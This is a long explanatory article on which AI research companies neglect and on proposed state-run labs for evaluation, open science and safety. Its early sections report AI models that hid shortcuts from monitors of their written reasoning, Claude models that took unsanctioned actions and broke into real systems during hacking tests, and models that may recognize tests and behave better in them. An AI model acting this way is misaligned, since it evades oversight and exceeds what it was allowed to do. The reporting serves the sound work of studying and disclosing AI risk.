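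Neither the mapping nor the survey measured how much companies spend on safety, and paper counts are a poor substitute. The compute accounts mentioned earlier don't show this either, because they combine safety research with research to make models more capable.

### Bad news that companies publish about themselves

Companies have published quite a few embarrassing findings, which suggests that they care about more than looking safe. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, describes a mistake in one of its training runs. Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it to look for cheating. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but that did not mean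 that the model took fewer of them. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Competitors can learn from the published account for free, which makes it a spillover.

Anthropic has also published some worse findings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, it found a set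 that its search had missed, which led to the fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage and found nothing else as serious.

An outsider would need the company's cooperation to do such a search, but the fourth case became known partly because an outsider was about to look.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these incidents, and another during a British government test, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about the British test, in which a Claude model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*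 (2026), Anthropic gave Congress a more flattering account, saying in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

Companies have also accepted commercial costs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a critic by listing costly choices the company had made, including strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Most were business decisions, and they don't show that Anthropic pays for research without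 commercial value. The slowdowns followed public incidents, so they are better evidence that companies respond to visible harm than that they look for problems nobody has noticed yet.

Even so, the leading companies probably do not neglect alignment as a whole. They have the models, transcripts and compute to work on it, and a commercial reason to do so, because an unreliable model is a worse product.

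### What outsiders can check

Companies can do a lot of safety work and still leave outsiders unable to judge whether it is enough. Anthropic's risk reports are a good test because few others are as detailed. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page report that raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the company also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in one of its automated safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to other admissions, including a production training run that trained a model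 directly on misaligned behavior, and agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

The argument for the "low" rating combines three claims by Anthropic: its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The company also lists ways this argument could be wrong. For example, its models may recognize tests more often than it believes and behave better in them.

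Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

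The reason for the rating therefore matters more than the rating itself. Limited capability will no longer support the rating once models become more capable, as every developer is trying to make them. If the rating had rested mainly on alignment training, it might have held for the next model too.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report and lacked the wider access that Anthropic has since promised evaluators. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it did neither, and METR changed no conclusions.

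In November METR published a deeper investigation, for which Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

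Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well have been sincere. Details of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals go faster, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. But outside readers can't tell how much each motive contributed, and they have to trust METR's reading of evidence it isn't allowed to show.

### Evaluation as a public good

Many people can use the same reliable test result at once. A regulator, a hospital choosing software and a rival developer all learn from it, and the tester can charge few of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into a formal model of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A model's published score s is

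s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is its true quality, ξ is systematic bias (for example, because the questions had leaked into its training data), ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. Doubling B cuts the variance from random error to a quarter.

Benchmarks become less valid over time. A question separates two models only if its difficulty is close to what the best models can do, so a benchmark that every model passes is no longer very useful. Replacing it requires experts who can still write questions that are difficult for the best models, and Esposito and Zhang assume that such questions become increasingly expensive as models improve.

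The producer of a benchmark pays its whole cost but receives only a fraction α of its value. Suppose that spending I million dollars produces information worth 20√I million dollars to society as a whole. Society does best when the producer spends $100 million, which yields a benefit of $200 million. A producer that captures a fifth of the value does best by spending only $4 million. These numbers are illustrative, and Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 without measuring it. Companies do have some reasons to pay for tests, including regulators' demands and customers' doubts.

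Benchmarks also differ from ordinary public goods because using them can destroy their value. Once developers have seen a question, they can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and later scores mean less. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend secret pools of current questions, with open procedures, independent governance and steady public or semi-public funding. A public testing lab could publish its methods and results while keeping some of its questions secret.

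Companies may do too little testing because it is a public good. A separate argument for independent testing is that companies' own tests may be biased. Delaney and colleagues observe that a company has reason to design tests its own models will pass. Paying an outside tester only partly solves this, because testers may compete for business by being lenient, as some financial auditors have. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers can gain from understating what a model can do if strong capabilities would bring stricter rules. For these reasons, Delaney and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do.

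Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak because bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them.

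Gyges goes too far, though, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points and has disclosed the redactions that mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. But METR cannot insist on access or publication.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators have too little to verify, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants third parties to form hypotheses, look for evidence, and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and outside scientists could judge how good the evaluators are. Those scientists might also balance speed and safety differently from company employees, because they would suffer from a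 catastrophe too but gain less from moving fast.

The evidence supports testing by an organization whose budget, access and right to publish do not depend on the companies it tests. This organization does not have to be a government. Several governments already run testing institutes, but Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, has also given $25 million in grants for benchmarks of AI agents.

### Alternatives to scaling

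Today's leading models are all large neural networks, and developers improve them largely with more compute, more data and better training. Some researchers want a different starting point. In "guaranteed safe AI", they would specify exactly what a system must never do, then seek a mathematical proof that it stays below a chosen level of risk. In agent foundations, they try to define concepts such as goals and agency precisely enough to design systems around them. Proponents of whole brain emulation would copy the workings of the human brain, hoping the result would have more human values.

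Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers in this group. Companies have little incentive to do this work because it may take many years, the first systems would probably be less capable than existing ones, and it would mean moving away from methods that still work well. A company would adopt an alternative that made its models more capable, but it has much less reason to look for one whose main advantage is safety.

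But a field can be small without being unfairly neglected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading advocate of agent foundations, moved away from the field because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time. Respondents to the 2025 survey ranked traditional machine-learning theory near the bottom, though the survey's scale favored projects that could show results within two years. Britain's government-run Advanced Research and Invention Agency has already backed guaranteed safe AI with £59 million. Companies probably do neglect alternatives to scaling, but whether those alternatives should get more public money depends on how promising they are, and experts disagree about that.

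### Basic science that anyone can read

Companies study how large models learn because they need the answers, but they may not publish them. Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, argued in The Hill (*The case for federally funded AI research*) that only the largest firms could still do the best work, and that they had reasons to keep much of it secret. One of his examples was memorization, a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over it, and if OpenAI had discovered that the problem could never be fully solved, it might not have wanted to say so.

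Ball wrote in the early months of the lawsuit, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Developers did not release the training code of most notable models of 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted knowledge that might help competitors, and the basic science of training is that kind of knowledge.

Researchers still post thousands of AI papers a month, and Delaney and colleagues point out that academics can improve interpretability methods without the largest models. The gap is therefore mainly in the science of frontier models, including which abilities appear at which scale. In the survey, forecasting such abilities had the highest combined score, though only three or four people rated it. One respondent worried that these forecasts would also help developers build more capable models. Secrecy can sometimes benefit the public as well as the company, and a public lab would also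 have to decide what to release.

### Users who cannot pay

Companies have little to sell to patients in poor countries and speakers of small languages, so they have little commercial incentive to do research for them. The cancer trials discussed earlier show how strongly commercial returns can steer medical research, but it is harder to show that AI companies have neglected these groups.

Companies often haven't neglected research on adding languages to their models. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) produced a translation model for 200 languages, with weights that researchers could download, and Google added 110 languages to its translation service in 2024. Adding a language to a model that already handles a hundred costs much less than building a new product, and it brings in users and goodwill. Languages with little written text are the most likely to miss out, because someone first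 has to record speakers and pay people to transcribe the recordings. Companies have a good economic reason to neglect that work, but much of it needs linguists and local communities more than an AI lab.

General scientific AI tools can be applied to neglected diseases at little extra cost. Google DeepMind and a European public institute have released free predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, including those of parasites that cause tropical diseases. But someone still has to choose a target, make a drug and pay for clinical trials. The shortage of paying customers is most damaging at those later, expensive stages, so better AI alone would probably not produce the missing treatments.

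### How well supported is each claim of neglect?

The ranking below is this reference's own judgment. It ranks research only by how much companies neglect it, so a high rank does not mean that the work is more valuable or needs a state-run lab.

1. Independent evaluation has the strongest support. A company can test its own models very thoroughly, but it cannot supply independence from itself. METR's experience also shows that a capable outsider still depends on the company for access and for permission to publish. The main doubt is how much philanthropists and existing government institutes already do.

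2. Openly published science of frontier models comes next. Companies have a clear motive for secrecy, and there is direct evidence of it in unreleased training code and redacted findings. It ranks below evaluation because companies do publish some of this science, and because universities can do part of the rest.

3. Alternatives to scaling have weak commercial incentives behind them and almost no company papers. But the count ends in July 2024, and the lack of interest may partly reflect a reasonable judgment that the ideas won't work.

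4. Applications for people who cannot pay vary too much for a general verdict. Neglect is likely for languages with hardly any written text and for drugs without a market, but companies have served many other small languages as a by-product of their main work.

5. Alignment and interpretability as a whole have the weakest claim, since companies do a lot of this research and their products benefit from it. Narrower claims are more convincing. Security against foreign states is too expensive for one firm to justify, and nobody clearly owns the accidents that several companies' systems might cause together.

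## Which state labs have been proposed to fill the gaps?

In May 2023 Labour for the Long Term, a group that urges Britain's Labour Party to plan further ahead, proposed spending £11 billion on a national cloud and a language model nicknamed BritGPT. The group wanted BritGPT to address market failures, not to match American companies' models in size. That aim is close to the idea that a state should build only what companies leave undone.

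Such a remit still needs a list of the market failures it covers. Independent testing would qualify, and so would speech data for languages with almost no written text. Without a list, a minister wanting a popular project could claim that a free chatbot for small businesses also corrects a market failure, although companies already give chatbots away. The national cloud is harder to defend as a response to market failure, because renting out computing power is a large business. When the British government later set out to expand the country's computing capacity, three companies committed $17 billion to data centres, according to GZERO Media's *British PM wants sovereign AI*. A public cloud could still be worth having to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, but that is a different goal from supporting neglected research.

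Most of the proposals that followed were more specific about what companies leave undone.

### Testing and understanding other people's models

A month after the BritGPT proposal, Blair and Hague (2023), a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader, proposed a national laboratory with a clearer job. Their Tony Blair Institute report, *A New National Purpose*, gave it the placeholder name Sentinel. Its staff would develop ways to examine and control advanced models, keep the government's understanding close to the cutting edge, and look for kinds of AI that are easier to interpret than large language models. They would study the most capable systems but not push capability further unless safety improved too. Companies could share code and model details voluntarily at first, and the law might later require it. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to become, within five years,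 the core of an international regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Laboratories and regulators are usually separate. A bridge inspector applies engineering that is already well understood, but an inspector of AI models has to do research to find out what to inspect, because nobody can yet predict from theory everything a new model will be able to do. Blair and Hague wrote that "regulation is research; research is regulation". If they are right, a government cannot specify the work in advance and buy it under contract, which is one of the cases where running a lab makes sense. Companies are also poorly placed to do this work, since they are the ones being inspected.

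Blair and Hague set no budget, but they thought it better to fund nothing than a lab too small to matter globally. For scale, they noted that DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year before Google merged it with another of its AI teams. That was three to five times the £200 million to £300 million a year that they estimated the British state was then spending on AI altogether.

Most of Sentinel's programme passes the market test, because the claims that the market neglects independent testing and alternatives to scaling are among the better supported. Its dealings with companies are more worrying. Blair and Hague suggested rewarding cooperative companies with public data for training, which would make the lab a supplier to the firms whose models it was judging.

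The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has published two plans for the Department of Commerce that focus more on testing. One, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would enlarge an existing government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In mid-2025 CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year. The proposed "CAISI+" would have $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million in setup funding, and would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff.

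Part of the set-up money would go to a computing site secure enough to withstand attacks by a hostile state. Some tests require a model's weights, and any copy of them can be stolen, so a government lab that asks a company for them has to guard them extremely well. The Federation cites researchers who found that neither existing data centres nor AI labs are secure enough. The site could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas one training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 model used 16,000. Without such a site, CAISI+ could not safely host a model, and its tests would be much more limited.

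Much of this work would have no commercial supplier. Some of the tests would use information about nuclear weapon design, which a company cannot obtain without the government's permission. The director would also send threat assessments to the President and could call emergency meetings of senior security officials. Early warnings of this kind are a public good. CAISI+ would also do alignment and interpretability research, though companies already do a lot of it. The Federation expects 40 to 60 percent of the staff to work on technical research, including evaluations, so the amount of duplication would depend on how the director assigned them. An independent review after three years would give Congress a chance to adjust the lab's scope.

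### The laboratory that would also promote exports

The Federation of American Scientists' other plan, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, followed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and proposes a different legal form. The laboratory (NAIL) would be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a university, non-profit or company runs for a government agency under a long-term agreement. The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. The sponsoring agency sets an FFRDC's objectives but leaves it some freedom in how to meet them. An FFRDC can also pay its employees more than a government office could, because they are not civil servants.

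The Federation described a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have a few dozen researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compared the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Both versions would mostly study models that companies have already trained. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to establish after the first announcement, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

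US procurement rules already contain a version of the neglect test. Before an agency can sponsor an FFRDC, it must show that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need. It must also have enough expertise to judge the center's work, and the operator must be free of conflicts of interest. The Federation argued that there is a need because work in industry and universities is neither comprehensive nor sufficient for the department's purposes. That is plausible for the science of measurement, but the claim still needs support from a survey of who does what. The Federation was more careful about existing FFRDCs, explaining, for example, that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defence.

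NAIL's mission also goes beyond research. It would develop evaluations, work on interpretability and control, and help the department set international standards, enforce export controls and promote American AI products abroad. The Federation saw these tasks as compatible because foreign customers are more likely to buy products that a credible laboratory has measured. This argument has some merit, since a trusted standard helps every American exporter, including those that paid nothing towards it, so no single company has enough reason to develop one.

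But if NAIL found a serious flaw in a leading American model a week before a trade mission, its sponsor would have a reason to delay publication, and foreign buyers would know that. The plan also singles out security concerns in foreign models, which is reasonable for a national laboratory but would make the lab's comparisons less convincing abroad. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because the same agency promoted nuclear power and regulated it. NAIL would not regulate anything, so its conflict would be milder. The remedy would be to give the laboratory control over publication and leave promotion to another part of the department.

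Export promotion itself is not a gap that needs a laboratory. Companies have every reason to sell their own products.

### Research that companies might consider too dangerous

Samuel Hammond wanted a state project to build models more powerful than the market would produce, which the labs above would avoid doing. He set out the idea in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), which expanded on an essay he had written for Politico. The US government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture overseen by the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do alignment research together. The government would build secure data centres, some cut off from outside networks. It would also give academic researchers access to large models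 and train models for its own use.

Hammond compared the rules to those for biological laboratories. Companies could continue ordinary product work freely. For somewhat more powerful models, they would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the weights secret. The riskiest training runs could happen only in the government's own facilities.

Hammond's economic argument was that some experiments are informative but not profitable. A company has little reason to train a large model years before it can sell access to it. A government could do so, and would then see dangerous abilities early. It could also train AI systems to misbehave, which Hammond thought too risky for a private body, or fund inefficient models that were easier to interpret. He wanted "several billion dollars" for the project. Estimates at the time put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 as high as $200 million,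 and at that price each billion would have paid for five such runs.

Some of these reasons now hold up better than others. American firms invest so much in AI that a few billion dollars would no longer take a government far beyond what companies can afford. Models that sacrifice performance for interpretability still look commercially unattractive, as do the deliberately misbehaving "model organisms" described earlier. But researchers can study misbehaviour in models well below the frontier, which would be a much smaller project than Hammond's.

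The risk would come mainly from the large training runs. Hammond accepted that the project might accidentally create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and preferred that this happen under controlled conditions. He reasoned that if alignment was as hard as the pessimists believed, humanity was either doomed already or would get solid evidence for shutting everything down. He didn't account for a danger that would exist only because the project went ahead. In the race model described earlier, forcing companies into one venture should usually help because it reduces the number of competing teams, but building a more powerful model than any of them planned doesn't have that benefit.

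Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, was more worried about what governments would do with such a project. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies to build defences against "rogue" AI systems that pursue harmful goals. The danger could come from criminals, hostile governments or a developer's mistake. Regulation might reduce it, but some countries would have weak rules and some people would ignore them, so Bengio wanted a second line of defence. If an attacker's AI was smarter than any human, the defenders would need comparable AI.

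The laboratories would be independent non-profits funded mostly by governments. Bengio rejected a for-profit form because investors would want revenue, and an AI that cannot act autonomously, for example, would be safer but have far fewer commercial uses. He rejected government control because a state might use the results for military or economic dominance, or against its political opponents. Instead, an umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set their safety standards, and the laboratories' rules would forbid such uses. Having several laboratories in different countries would also give some protection if one lost control of an AI, or if democracy failed in its host country.

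This proposal only partly fits the definition of state-run labs used here, because governments would fund the research without directing it. The work would also be more secretive than most public science, because publishing a defence could help an attacker get around it. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio described classified research that laboratories would share only within the network. They would pass on harmless by-products, such as medical applications, to universities and companies.

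A defence can be a public good even if it is kept secret. A market would probably provide too little protection against epidemics, and even less against an AI that nobody has built yet. It already provides some cyber defence, because banks and hospitals pay security companies to protect their own computer systems. Bengio's proposed network would therefore have to concentrate on threats that spread between organisations or countries. Bengio gave no budget, and defensive AI that can outmatch the most capable attackers could be very expensive.

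### Labs that would build AI for the public

Other proposals respond to the power of large technology companies. In 2023, the American security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called for a federal programme to develop reusable AI models. Their essay, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, is on Schneier on Security and first appeared in Foreign Policy. Federal agencies would employ the experts and direct the work. The government could concentrate on training the underlying models and leave chips, data centres and most applications to companies. Schneier and Sanders put the computing cost of one competitive training run at $100 million or more, but gave no budget for the programme.

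Schneier and Sanders considered two cheaper solutions and rejected both. The government could buy or license companies' models, but the public would learn little about how they were trained and have no control over the process. Non-profits could build open models, but their donors and leaders might change course, as OpenAI's had. A government lab has a similar weakness, because a new administration can redirect an agency. Schneier and Sanders conceded that a public lab might be slower and produce worse models, but they thought wider access would make up for this.

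*Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, a shorter piece by Schneier, compares the public option to public roads and the postal service. A public model would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice for private models to meet, without replacing them. This is an argument about competition and accountability, for a product that companies already sell. Small firms can also build on existing open-weight models, but they usually can't get a full account of the training data and methods, or any say in the choices behind them. A state lab limited to filling gaps could publish a well-documented model for researchers to study, and it could succeed without attracting millions of users.

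The British AI Corporation, by contrast, would eventually depend mainly on income from the people and organisations using its products. Brandon Jackson proposed it, with the BBC as a model, in an essay for a June 2024 Chatham House collection (Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues, 2024). Its charter would commit it to building AI that strengthens "fairness, honesty and creativity". It would start with £250 million in seed money and get cheap access to public supercomputers for as long as it kept to its mission.

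Jackson expected the seed money to pay for hundreds of experts at market rates for several years. Split among 300 people over four years, the money would come to about £208,000 per person per year, with nothing left for other expenses. The corporation would therefore need customers quite soon.

Relying on product revenue is a problem for a lab with a public mission. In the earlier example, a company declines a project that costs 10 and brings in only 8. A public corporation that relies on product revenue would also have to decline it, or fund it with profits from something else. To earn those profits, it would need products that people prefer to Google's or OpenAI's, and its engineers would spend much of their time on them. The corporation would drift towards what the market already supplies, even if everyone in it believed in the charter.

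Jackson saw the dependence on users as an advantage because it would force the corporation to build things people wanted. According to the essay in Chatham House's collection, this had worked for the early BBC, which took a share of the income from every radio set sold. But the BBC earned money whenever people took up radio, and it did not have to win listeners from several established broadcasters with much larger budgets. A levy on all commercial AI services would be closer to the BBC's funding, and it would let the corporation choose projects that could not pay for themselves.

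Parts of Jackson's programme do address gaps, such as the lack of tools for moving data and models between suppliers. Dominant companies have little reason to build these tools because they gain when customers find it hard to leave. Smaller firms might sell them, but a free common standard would benefit everyone. Jackson also wanted the corporation to pay museums, libraries and other cultural institutions for access to their data, and to switch off products that made society less fair. Both would cost the corporation money and would be among the first things it cut if revenue fell short. Its cheap computing time is a useful safeguard because the government could withdraw it if the corporation abandoned its mission, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular chatbot served that mission by making Britain more honest.

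The Tony Blair Institute's later plan has a narrower purpose. *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), published on 5 March, argued that Britain could not compete with the United States or China at the frontier and did not need to. It recommended turning the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which already builds software for the civil service, into a national open-source laboratory. The laboratory would have a small core technical team, offer fellowships to outside contributors, and report to a minister or a senior official in the prime minister's office. The institute gave no budget.

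The laboratory would do several kinds of work, which the market neglects to different degrees. It would help maintain open-source software that much of the economy depends on. This is a clear case of spillover, because a firm that fixes a fault in a shared program also benefits the program's other users. Preparing high-quality public datasets for researchers is similar. The laboratory would also adapt existing open models for health care and science. Companies will do that themselves where hospitals or drug developers are willing to pay, so the laboratory would have to look for uses without such customers. Shared tools for government departments might save money, but suppliers already compete to sell to governments.

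To show how important open source is, the institute cited an estimate that it contributed £46.5 billion to the British economy in 2020. That figure measures what people have already produced without a national laboratory, so it doesn't show how much maintenance remains undone. Much of that maintenance may not need a lab either, because a government can pay the volunteers who look after an important program to spend more time on it.

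### The proposals side by side

The last two columns are our judgment of each programme. "None given" means the proposal included no sum for the lab as a whole.

| Proposal | Legal form | Budget | Work a market would probably leave | Work companies already do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BritGPT (2023) | State-funded model and cloud | £11bn | Depends on how the remit is read | Cloud computing |
| Sentinel (2023) | National laboratory tied to a regulator | None given; DeepMind's £1bn a year as a yardstick | Independent tests; alternatives to scaling | Much interpretability research |
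| Manhattan Project for AI Safety (2023) | Compulsory venture of state and companies | Several billion dollars | Deliberately unsafe or inefficient models | Very large training runs |
| Bengio's network (2023) | Independent non-profits with mostly public money | None given | Shared defences against rogue AI | Cyber defence for paying customers |
| Public option (2023) | Federal programme | None given | Fully documented models, with public input | General-purpose models |
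| British AI Corporation (2024) | Chartered public corporation | £250m, then income from users | Tools for changing supplier | Popular AI products |
| CAISI+ (2025) | Centre inside the Commerce Department | $67m–$155m a year, plus set-up | Tests with secret weights and classified data; emergency warnings | Part of its alignment research |
| National AI Laboratory | FFRDC | Tens of millions of dollars a year, up to about $130m | Common methods of measurement | Selling American AI abroad |
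| Open-source lab (2026) | Unit inside the British government | None given | Maintaining shared software; public datasets | Adapting models for paying sectors |

Testing labs are among the cheapest of the proposed labs and have the strongest case for filling a gap. They are cheap partly because companies have already paid to train the models being tested. A lab costs far more if it has to build large models or, like BritGPT, supply the infrastructure as well. There is little sign that the extra money would go to more neglected work.

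### What became of the proposals

None of these labs exists in the form its authors described, but governments have taken up some of the ideas.

In the United States, both of the Federation's plans would still build on CAISI. The Federation wanted CAISI+ to reach full capacity by early 2027. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill on AI standards, which the Senate sent to committee (US Senate, 2026). The bill shows some support in both parties for government work in this area, but its introduction provides no money for a laboratory. No agency appears to have issued the formal notices that would announce NAIL as a new FFRDC.

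Hammond's project has not happened either. The Department of Energy, where he suggested housing it, has pursued a different partnership. PolicyRisk's *DOE's Call* (2025), a summary of an official notice, describes a planned consortium with companies to organise the department's scientific data and develop self-improving AI models for science, energy and national security. Such models might serve research that has no paying customers, but making AI improve itself is nearly the opposite of what a safety project would start with. The federal government has also not created the general public option that Schneier and Sanders wanted, since AuroraGPT has a narrower purpose.

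Bengio's network would have needed an agreement among several governments, which they have not made. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to develop safer kinds of AI. It has the independence he wanted, but it lacks public funding, as its first money came from philanthropists. Because it is only one laboratory, it also lacks a network's protection against a single point of failure.

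Labour, BritGPT's intended sponsor, won the 2024 election. GZERO Media reports that Keir Starmer's government then cancelled $1.7 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing infrastructure. It later turned to "sovereign AI", relying heavily on private data centres. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts a subsequent plan at £1.1 billion, a tenth of what Labour for the Long Term had asked for. Interest in independence has grown since the United States placed export controls on Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its most capable models from users worldwide. According to the New Statesman, Andy Burnham's team was reportedly preparing a "reset" of AI strategy towards British alternatives. That would respond to dependence on American suppliers, but it would not necessarily pay for anything that companies neglect.

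Sentinel came closest to being built, though under another name. When Blair and Hague published their report, the government had already launched a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. They considered it a step in the right direction but too small. The taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Britain still lacks the regulator that Sentinel was supposed to advise. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. A lab can start work before the rules exist, but until they do, no one is required to act on its findings.

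The British AI Corporation has attracted less official interest. In October 2026 the government announced another £60 million for its Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in private companies instead of building products itself. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) also differs from Jackson's 2024 essay, recommending that Britain pool public-service technology with its allies and warning against "rickety national silos".

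Two university labs come closest to the open-source laboratory. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes a six-year, £60 million award from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body. One lab, BOLD, combines groups at Oxford, Imperial College and University College London (UCL). Its researchers plan to look for ways to train AI without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a model's parameters. They will also work on AI that assists scientists and robots that learn from limited data, and will release training software, model weights and test data. The other lab, SOFAIR, led by UCL, will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware.

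The funders of these labs explicitly aimed to fill gaps. C2D3's *Coordinated call*, a notice from a Cambridge data-science centre, describes the competition as aimed at areas "not currently pursued by commercial AI labs" because the work is early-stage or high-risk. The labs did not result from the Tony Blair Institute's article, which appeared only six days before the 11 March deadline for teams to express interest. The government chose to support the work through grants to universities, so the state neither runs the labs nor sets their daily agenda.

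The funding averages £5 million a year for each lab, about 0.5% of DeepMind's budget before the merger. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presents this as recognition that Britain cannot compete with the largest companies on cash and computing power. A small budget is less of a handicap in searching for cheaper training methods than in building the largest model. However, the labs already face some commercial pressures. BOLD hopes to multiply its public funding through industry partnerships and to create spin-out companies. The AI minister described the purpose of both labs as making AI cheaper and easier for businesses and public services to adopt, which also interests companies.

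The newest British plan is for a laboratory meant to provide a more obvious public good. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £65 million will go to wider surveillance and medical countermeasures, and the AI Security Institute will receive an extra £120 million. Early detection of an epidemic also protects people in other countries, and the case that a market would provide too little of it is about as strong as it is for independent testing.

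OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the lab's public funding. The credits give its scientists far more to work with than the Treasury was willing to pay for, but also leave them reliant on models they do not control. If the companies end the credits, the government will have to cover the cost or run a smaller programme.

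## Would such a lab have to train its own frontier models?

The cheapest of the proposed labs would only study models that companies have already trained, while Hammond's project and the public-option plans would train their own large models. Whether a lab needs to train its own depends on how much access to a model's internals its research requires.

### Five levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an outsider sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's calculations, or the ability to train it further on chosen data. White-box access lets the outsider see and change everything inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) had already used these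 terms, which come from software testing.

The table uses five levels instead, because some questions are about how a model came to be the way it is, and researchers can't answer those by studying only the finished model. The costs are rough estimates and mostly leave out salaries.

| Access | A question it could answer | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Can it turn a published security fix into a working attack before users receive the fix? | $1,000 per attack |
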